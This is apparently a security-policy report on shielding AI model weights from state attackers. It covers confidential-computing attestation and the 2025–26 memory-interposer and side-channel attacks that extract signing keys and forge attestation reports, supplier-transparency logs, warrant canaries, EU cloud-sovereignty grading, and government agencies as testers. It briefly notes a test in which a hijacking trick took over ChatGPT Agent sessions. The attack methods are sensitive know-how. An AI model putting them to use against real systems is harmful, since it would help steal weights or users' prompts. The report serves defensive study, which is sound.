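On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the lab checks a report from the main processor together with one from the AI chip, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes. The system also encrypts the links between the chips. The weights sit unencrypted in the AI chip's memory because decrypting them for every calculation would take too long, according to *CloakLM* (2026). Access controls stop other programs from reading them. The memory is in the same package as the AI chip's processor, which makes it harder to tap than an ordinary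 memory module.

A valid attestation report shows that a genuine chip has signed a measurement of certain software, but not where the chip is or who has physical access to it. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, adds that the report may not cover all the software. Large cloud providers usually supply the first code that runs in their virtual machines, and customers can't inspect every step that follows.

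Confidential computing moves trust from the host to the chip's maker. Each chip holds a private signing key, and Intel or AMD signs the certificate for that key. If a government forced the maker to certify a false key, a fake machine would pass the lab's checks. No such order is publicly known. According to ANSSI, confidential computing cannot resist attackers who can coerce suppliers. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so the technology gives a French lab less protection from the US government than it gives an American lab from the authorities in Abu Dhabi.

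The key server also has to be outside the host's control. ANSSI warns that uploading your own key to the host's service isn't enough, because you still have to trust the host to use it properly.

### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access can defeat these protections cheaply with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and British universities, uses an interposer that cost about $50. It redirects protected memory addresses to places the attacker can read, and it works on Intel and AMD systems with the older DDR4 memory. WireTap observes memory traffic without altering it. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, its interposer can be built from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, and the attack can extract the key that signs attestation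 reports.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended WireTap to the newer DDR5 memory, also for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attack works because server processors encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way every time. While the processor signs a report, its software looks up table entries that depend on the secret key. The attackers first record how each entry looks when encrypted. They then watch which entries the processor reads while producing a single signature, which is enough to work out the key a few bits at a time.

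With that key, an attacker can sign false reports for software that runs without any protection. Chuang and colleagues also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own and ran AI workloads without protection. A host ordered to do so could use the same method against a lab. It would extract a key from one machine, start an unprotected machine, send the lab a forged report and receive the key that decrypts the weights.

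The chip makers replied that their products don't promise to resist physical attacks. Intel kept that position in its notice on the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), and told the researchers that a processor update can't fix the memory encryption. Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for customers who trust their host and fear intruders or other customers. A host acting under a government order is a different case, because its technicians open servers every day. SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device* reports that the researchers named law enforcement and tampering with memory modules in transit among the ways an attacker might get access.

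Two attacks from 2026 need no physical access. Researchers at ETH Zurich found that a host could skip two steps in the startup firmware of AMD servers, then read and change the memory of protected machines and forge their reports. AMD released fixes in April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a host can reconstruct users' prompts on Intel machines without reading encrypted memory. Before a language model processes text, a program looks up each piece of a word in a table, and the host can infer the words from which parts of memory the program touches. The researchers warned Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies in November 2025. A lookup that touches memory in the same pattern for every word prevents the attack, and the researchers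 showed that it is fast enough to use.

Newer chips may fix the memory encryption, but Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers waiting for them unrealistic for now. As a stopgap, he proposes that the organisation running a data centre sign a certificate for each of its processors' unique identities. Someone who extracts a key from a machine at home could then no longer pass that machine off as one in the data centre. Sakurai, whose company sells confidential computing, excludes attackers with access to the organisation's own machines. The certificate therefore doesn't help if a government orders the organisation that signs it to cooperate. It would help more if the lab owned the servers, issued the certificates itself and controlled the room where the servers are kept.

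ANSSI concludes that the technology isn't secure enough against a hostile administrator making targeted, active attacks, and that customers who fear such attacks should use dedicated hardware or a provider they trust. An assessor can still give a lab some credit for using it, because otherwise a host's employee can copy a machine's memory with a few commands. On fully updated machines that use the technology, the known ways to read arbitrary memory require somebody to install a device in a particular server. That takes more people and time, which a state can easily supply.

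### Making secret orders visible

Some systems are meant to prevent a company from obeying a secret order without leaving public evidence. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. For every software version it runs on the servers, Apple adds a fingerprint to an append-only public log, like the ones for certificates. The phone encrypts a request only for servers whose attestation matches an entry in the log. Apple promises to publish the software behind each entry within 90 days so that outside researchers can examine it. An outside relay hides the user's internet address, which makes it hard to send one person's requests to a special server.

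If a government ordered Apple to run a version of its server software that copied prompts, phones would not use it unless Apple added it to the log, where researchers could find it. But the log shows only that a version exists, so somebody would have to study it to find the back door, and a skilled attacker would make that look like an ordinary bug. The false certificates for jabber.ru were in public logs for months before anyone noticed. Apple also designs the servers' chips and writes the phone software that checks the servers, so one government with power over Apple could try to change several parts of the system at once.

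An AI lab could use such a log to reassure its customers and also demand one from its suppliers. The lab's machines would then install a firmware update only if the maker had published the update's fingerprint in the log. A maker ordered to prepare a special version for one lab would have to publish evidence of it or give everybody the same version. The lab would need a person or program to compare the log with the maker's announced releases.

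A warrant canary is a statement a company regularly publishes that it has never received a certain kind of secret order. If it receives one, it stops publishing the statement. The law may forbid the company to announce the order, but perhaps can't force it to keep publishing a false statement. No American court has settled that question.

Canaries have been hard to interpret. Apple said in its first transparency report, in 2013, that it had never received an order under one section of the Patriot Act. The statement was missing from later reports, and nobody outside could tell whether Apple had received an order or changed its wording. Reddit's canary disappeared in 2016, and its chief executive said only that he had been advised not to comment. Riseup, an email provider for activists, stopped updating its canary in late 2016. In February 2017 it confirmed that it had received two sealed FBI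 warrants, which concerned extortion and ransomware, not activism. The canary covered so many kinds of order that its readers had spent months fearing something worse.

A cloud company that receives thousands of orders a year can't publish a general canary. A lab could ask for a narrower one that covers specific acts, such as a monthly statement that no employee of the host has opened the lab's servers or used emergency access to its account. The host's lawyers might refuse, and some laws would not allow it. Australia, for instance, prohibits revealing whether certain warrants for journalists' data exist. The lab should investigate if a canary disappears, but its continued presence is poor evidence that nothing has happened.

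### Grading exposure to foreign law

An assessor can also ask a supplier what it would be able to do under an order, because secrecy rules seldom cover the answer. When French senators asked Microsoft such a question in 2025, the company's legal director said he couldn't rule out handing French data to American authorities. He might not have been free to say whether Microsoft had received a particular secret order.

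France certifies cloud providers on such questions through ANSSI's SecNumCloud, a set of security rules whose 2022 version added protection against foreign law. The provider must have its headquarters in the European Union, and shareholders from outside the Union may hold no more than 24% individually and 39% together. Foreign subcontractors must be technically unable to reach customers' data. An independent centre audits the provider, but ANSSI decides whether to certify it, according to LSTI's *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding security standards*. ANSSI has stated that confidential computing alone does not satisfy the foreign-law rules, so an American host can't qualify just by encrypting its memory.

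The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) grades providers instead of passing or failing them. It has five levels, from SEAL-0, where companies outside the Union have exclusive control, to SEAL-4, where the provider answers only to EU law and has no critical foreign dependency. A provider gets a level for each of eight objectives, and a buyer can set a minimum for each. Providers that reach the minimums also receive a total score, with these weights:

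| Objective | Weight |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 20% |
| Strategic (ownership, financing, jobs and investment in the EU) | 15% |
| Operational | 15% |
| Technology | 15% |
| Legal and jurisdictional | 10% |
| Data and AI, including who controls the encryption keys | 10% |
| Security and compliance | 10% |
| Environmental sustainability | 5% |

A provider that got zero for law and full marks for everything else would score 90%. The European Commission explains law's low weight by pointing to safeguards elsewhere in its purchasing rules, and a minimum level for legal independence would exclude such a provider. A lab that used the score without the minimum levels could choose a host that a hostile government can order to hand over everything.

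The Commission first used the framework to award a €180 million contract in April 2026. Providers had to reach SEAL-2. Three of the four winning bids reached SEAL-3, according to the European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026). The fourth reached SEAL-2. It uses services from S3NS, a joint venture of Thales and Google in which only EU companies operate Google's technology. S3NS had obtained France's SecNumCloud certification in December 2025. The two results are consistent because SecNumCloud mainly covers who can reach the data, while SEAL-3 also requires a service to withstand the loss of its foreign suppliers.

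The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would create four levels of cloud sovereignty. The third would require EU ownership and control, although the European Commission could recognise some providers from outside the EU, according to Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026). The highest level would in effect exclude providers under American control, but the Commission expects only about 1% of workloads to need it, according to Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*.

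### The Huawei evaluation centre

Britain tried to deal with a foreign supplier by inspecting its products. In 2010 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, opened an evaluation centre in Banbury. Huawei paid for the centre, but the staff had British security clearances, and from 2014 an oversight board led by British intelligence officials reported on the centre's work. The staff could read Huawei's source code, which is more access than almost any customer gets.

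After eight years, the board could still give only limited assurance, partly because the staff could not confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. Compiling the same source twice did not reliably produce the same program, so they had nothing to compare with the equipment in use. The poor quality of the code was another reason. In 2019 the board reported that one product contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, some of them with known flaws. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects, but in software with so many mistakes, reviewers could hardly have told a deliberate flaw from an accidental one.

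Britain decided in July 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by the end of 2027. It acted because new American sanctions would force Huawei to use different chips, which Britain's inspection centre could not have vouched for. The centre's inspections had still been useful, because they found real vulnerabilities and gave Britain grounds to limit where operators used the equipment.

An AI lab buying network encryptors could insist on a build process that always turns the same source code into the same program, which the centre lacked. A reviewer could then compile the code and compare the result's fingerprint with that of the program on the device. This is practical for a small encryption device with well-organised software, but much harder for a cloud company's entire system, which changes every day.

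### What an AI lab can borrow

Critics argue that schemes such as SecNumCloud protect local industry in the name of security. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, noted that all four companies certified by the end of 2021 were French (ITIF, 2021). ITIF (2022) also argued that the rules break Europe's trade commitments to treat foreign cloud companies no worse than local ones. The EU framework supports part of this criticism, because it rewards jobs and investment in Europe, which don't affect whether a foreign court can order a copy of a disk. The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* cites both foreign data-access laws and Europe's untapped industrial strength as reasons for the proposal.

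The mixed motives don't make the legal risk imaginary, as Microsoft's testimony shows. A lab can leave out the industrial criteria and keep those about foreign orders, control of keys, the origin of firmware and the right to audit. It also has to replace the fixed adversary. SEAL-4 means freedom from non-EU governments, but an American lab might worry about French or German ones. The assessor should therefore list the governments that could give each supplier orders and combine that list with what the supplier holds. A hypothetical lab's table might look like this:

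| Supplier | Governments that could order it | What it holds | What an order could produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| American cloud host, site in Paris | United States, France | Encrypted disks and machine memory, but no master key | Unreadable disks; weights in memory, with more effort |
| French cloud host, site in Paris | France | The same, plus the master key | Readable weights from the disks |
| Emirati landlord of the lab's own servers | United Arab Emirates | Building, power and cables | Physical access to running machines |
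| German maker of network encryptors | Germany | The key that signs updates | A special update for the lab's devices |

A European sovereignty scheme would favour the French host over the American one. A lab that mainly fears an American order would probably agree. If the lab fears a French order, the American host is the better choice because it doesn't have the master key. The lab could make the French host safer by moving the key elsewhere, which is usually cheaper than moving the model.

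## Government agencies as testers

Hired testers need leg-ups, meaning access or information that the lab gives them, because they can't tap a cable or use a secret codebreaking method. An intelligence agency that has these abilities could in principle use them to test an AI lab with the lab's consent. American and British agencies work closely with AI labs, but mostly to find out what the labs' models can do, not how easily somebody could steal them.

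### What agencies test now

An agency tests a model's hacking abilities by giving it flawed software or a practice network and measuring how far it gets. Testing a lab's defences requires the agency's own staff to try to get into the lab's networks or buildings. A good result on one test is no evidence of a good result on the other, because a model that is useless as a hacker could still be poorly guarded and easy for a spy to copy.

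American model testing began at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST. CAISI first made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, then announced similar ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to the blog post *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026). An executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), then gave the NSA a central role. Under the order, the NSA's director uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.

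The White House finalised this scheme in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

Model tests sometimes reveal flaws in a lab's product. In September 2025, OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a program that browses the web for its user. Combined with a trick that hijacked the model, the flaws let an attacker take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The test improved customers' security, but it didn't show whether a state could get OpenAI's weights.

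Two American agencies test other organisations' networks by attacking them with permission. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), describes the NSA's free penetration tests for defence contractors and CISA's free red team exercises for public and private organisations.

| Body | What it tests | Does it attack a lab's own defences? |
|---|---|---|
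| CAISI | Models, before and after release | No |
| NSA, under the 2026 executive order | Models' hacking abilities | No |
| NSA's AI Security Center | Defence contractors' networks | Possible for a lab with a defence contract; no case is publicly known |
| CISA | Networks of organisations that ask | Possible; no case is publicly known |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Models and their safeguards | No |
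| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Mainly advises, and approves private testers | Not normally |

Recent American legislation addresses lab security but does not order any tests. Section 6601 of Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) requires the NSA's director to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by states, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")*, 2025). The NSA may classify the guidance. A Senate bill from October 2026 would add reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, 2026).

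A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, comes closest to ordering tests of labs. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies, covering joint red team exercises, staff vetting and data centre security, according to the law firm Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The NSA is to work through its AI Security Center, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists joint testing only as a possible part of the partnerships, so they may consist mainly of briefings. The deadline passed on 3 October, and no exercise against a lab's defences is publicly known.

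### What an agency could add

According to Mitch and colleagues, some government red teams base their attacks on classified reports about Russian and Chinese operations and can use methods that commercial testers have never seen. They also have more time. Commercial exercises usually last two or three months, whereas a CISA team spent eight months attacking one federal agency. But the Pentagon's testers have complained that secrecy keeps them from fully imitating the best attackers, so a lab shouldn't assume that a government team will use everything the government knows.

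An agency has somewhat more legal freedom than a private tester. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" by intelligence and police agencies, but another law has to authorise the activity. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets officials intercept communications without consent to test their own equipment, normally for at most 90 days, or to look for illegal taps by others. An agency might use the second power to check a lab's cable route for foreign listening devices. Neither power clearly permits a mock attack on a carrier's network, so the agency would probably also need the carrier's consent. A carrier may be more willing to give consent to a government than to a lab's contractor.

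A classified briefing might help a lab more than a test would, because intelligence agencies have some evidence of how likely a state is to attack, and exercises with leg-ups can't measure that likelihood. Agencies may know, for example, which suppliers a foreign service has already broken into and whether it is trying to steal model weights. Mitch and colleagues also suggest that labs tell the government about planned data centres abroad. One industry expert they interviewed complained that officials share too much technical detail that companies can get for themselves and too little information that would help executives make decisions.

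Lab staff would need security clearances to hear such briefings. Formal clearances require American citizenship, which many AI researchers don't have, and the agency that investigates applicants already has a large backlog. Lighter background checks could include foreigners but would require new legal powers.

A classified contract could also give a lab access to NSA-certified Type 1 encryption devices. The keys for these devices normally come through the NSA's key-management system. The devices would better protect the lab against China, but the lab would have to trust its own government with the keys.

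### The proposals

Mitch and colleagues set out four ways to govern lab security. Under the strictest, Congress would create a regulator that could send government penetration testers into labs and suspend operations at labs that broke the rules. Under the lightest, labs would regulate themselves but get more help, including free government red teams. To build trust, the testers could begin with a "purple team" exercise, in which they work openly with the lab's defenders instead of trying to surprise them.

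*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's essay for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes that the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA lead "live-fire" exercises against important AI systems every three months. The agencies would exploit previously unknown software flaws, break into buildings, deceive employees and test what a rogue insider could do. Labs would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly.

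Finding enough testers would be difficult. Four a year at each of five labs would total 20 exercises. If each lasted as long as CISA's eight-month operation, they would take 160 team-months a year, or more than 13 full-time teams. Government red teams already struggle to keep staff, and CISA's shrank in early 2025. The agencies could run shorter exercises, but would then lose one of their main advantages over commercial testers.

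The SL5 Task Force focuses on government help with vetting staff. Its draft standard sorts employees into five levels of sensitivity and checks them more thoroughly at each higher level. Thiergart and colleagues think this is about as close as a private company can get to government clearances, but are unsure whether it is enough to stop spies. Labs may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or a new law.

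*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda for the whole field, ranks projects with input from more than 20 experts. Better sharing of intelligence and incident reports came second in importance. A specification for top-tier red team exercises came second in cost-effectiveness, a score that also reflects how difficult a project is and how much others are already doing. Such a specification would let a customer compare tests by different teams, private or governmental.

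These proposals are less independent than they appear. Nevo is also a senior author of *AI Security Priorities*, and Mitch and colleagues thank Nevo for guidance on their research. Three of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red team exercises to labs and governments. They disclose this, and RAND asked outside reviewers to look for bias. The practical arguments may still be right, but the agreement between the proposals is little additional evidence for them.

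### When the agency wants to keep the flaw

Suppose the NSA tests a lab and finds a previously unknown flaw in the lab's VPN device, which several foreign ministries also use. If the NSA tells the maker, the lab gets a fix, but so do the ministries, and the NSA loses a way to spy on them.

The United States makes such decisions through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017:

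1. The agency that found the flaw reports it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret.
2. The secretariat informs the other members, including the CIA and the departments of Commerce, State and Homeland Security, within one business day.
3. Members with an interest in the flaw have five business days to support or oppose the recommendation.
4. If they can't agree, a review board decides, by majority vote if necessary. It considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how useful it is for spying.
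5. If the board chooses disclosure, the maker normally hears within seven business days. If it chooses secrecy, it reconsiders the decision every year.

The board can also compromise, for instance by telling some users how to protect themselves without explaining why. The NSA could then advise the lab to switch off one feature of its VPN, while the ministries stayed exposed. The process doesn't cover badly configured equipment, so the agency could immediately report many of the ordinary mistakes that testers find. The rules focus on weaknesses in information systems, so it's unclear how they apply to a new mathematical attack on a whole class of ciphers.

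Public figures don't show how often the US government decides to keep a flaw secret rather than disclose it. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it didn't say whether it had used them first. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence later reported that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, ten of which it had previously kept secret. The office did not publish how many flaws remained secret.

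A lab could refuse a test unless it gets every finding, including the unknown flaws. The agency would then have a reason to withhold its best attacks. A lab that records its own traffic might capture an attack program and give it to the maker of the product it targets, so the NSA would sensibly use only flaws it was willing to see fixed. If the testers failed, the lab still wouldn't know whether it could stop a state that used its best methods.

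### A verdict without evidence

An agency may be unable to publish how it attacked or even whether it succeeded, so outsiders would have to take its word. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab can resist a state, and the agency would pass 90% of labs that can. If it would also pass 10% of labs that can't, a pass should raise the customer's estimate to 90%. If it would pass 60% of those labs, perhaps because it held back its best methods or wanted to protect a leading national company, the estimate should rise only to 60%. The customer can't tell which of these two pass rates is closer to the truth.

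The new system for testing models already has this problem. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* says that some technical details should stay classified, but that the NSA should publish the abilities that make a model "covered", the standard of evidence and the procedure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also argues against judging AI by "institutional faith" instead of evidence that others can check.

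The same approach would work for tests of a lab's defences. An agency could publish the dates, the help the testers received, the targets they reached and the methods they were not allowed to try. It could also state whether it had withheld any findings from the lab. CISA published a detailed account of its eight-month exercise, describing the tested agency's mistakes without naming it. British intelligence officials also published specific criticism of Huawei's software, though they may have found it easier to criticise a Chinese company publicly than a British one.

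### Distrust of the tester

A French lab could hardly invite the NSA to attack its network, because the NSA is one of the agencies it needs to keep out. If an American lab did well in an NSA test, its foreign customers would have some evidence that China can't read their conversations, but no evidence that the United States can't. People may also wonder whether the NSA's advice leaves a weakness the NSA could exploit, because the agency is widely suspected of putting a backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator it promoted.

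American labs have their own reasons to hesitate. Mitch and colleagues list possible exposure of trade secrets, duties to protect users' data, disruption, and the risk that a discovered weakness will bring more government scrutiny. The last concern has grown because the NSA now examines unreleased models. VandeHei reported in December 2026 that the agency sometimes delays these models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A lab that invites the NSA to test its network would show its weaknesses to an agency that can affect its next product. The executive order says it creates no licensing requirement. A month earlier, Ball and Frazier (2026) had argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the administration had no authority to make such checks compulsory, but labs may still feel unable to refuse them.

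Government copies of test results are another target for foreign spies. The Congressional Research Service raises this risk for details of AI models, and a report on how to break into a lab would be at least as valuable to them.

### Other testers

Cleared private companies could do the testing with help from an agency. Under a British scheme called CHECK, the NCSC approves companies to test government systems, and their testers hold security clearances. Under the Bank of England's CBEST scheme, approved companies test banks with attacks based partly on government intelligence. A cleared company has no spying operations that would benefit from keeping a flaw secret, and it can give the lab a fuller report. It would still need to be given the access that a state could gain through cable taps and codebreaking, and it would know only what the agency chose to share. The agency could also control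 what the company published, and the company's wish to be hired again could discourage it from criticizing the lab.

A purely defensive agency has less reason to keep the flaws it finds secret. France's ANSSI and Germany's BSI are separate from their countries' foreign intelligence services, whereas Britain's NCSC is part of GCHQ. In 2013 a panel appointed by President Obama recommended moving the NSA's defensive branch to another agency, but in 2016 the NSA merged its offensive and defensive branches. CISA has no spying mission, but as part of Homeland Security it takes part in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, so other agencies could still argue for keeping a flaw it found secret. Defensive agencies also depend on the intelligence services for much of their knowledge of secret methods.

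Two allied states could each test the same lab and publish separate summaries. France might report a weakness that the United States would prefer to keep secret for its own use, or the reverse. Britain would add less as a second tester alongside the United States, because GCHQ and the NSA share so much of their work. But the lab would be letting in a foreign intelligence service, and its own government might object even if that service belonged to an ally. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that it is unclear whether the unpublished American framework lets labs share their models with foreign governments.

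| Tester | What an outsider could learn | What would stay in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, results secret | That a test took place, and perhaps whether the lab passed | How hard the agency tried; whether it kept any flaws |
| NSA, summary published | How long the test lasted, what it covered and how far the testers got | Which methods the agency held back |
| Defensive agency, summary published | The same, from a tester with less reason to keep flaws | Whether the testers knew the best state methods |
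| Cleared private company | More about the lab's weaknesses, if the lab and the agency agree to publish | What the agency left out of its briefing; whether the company went easy on a client |
| Two allied states, separate summaries | Whether governments with different interests reached the same result | Methods that both states want to keep secret |
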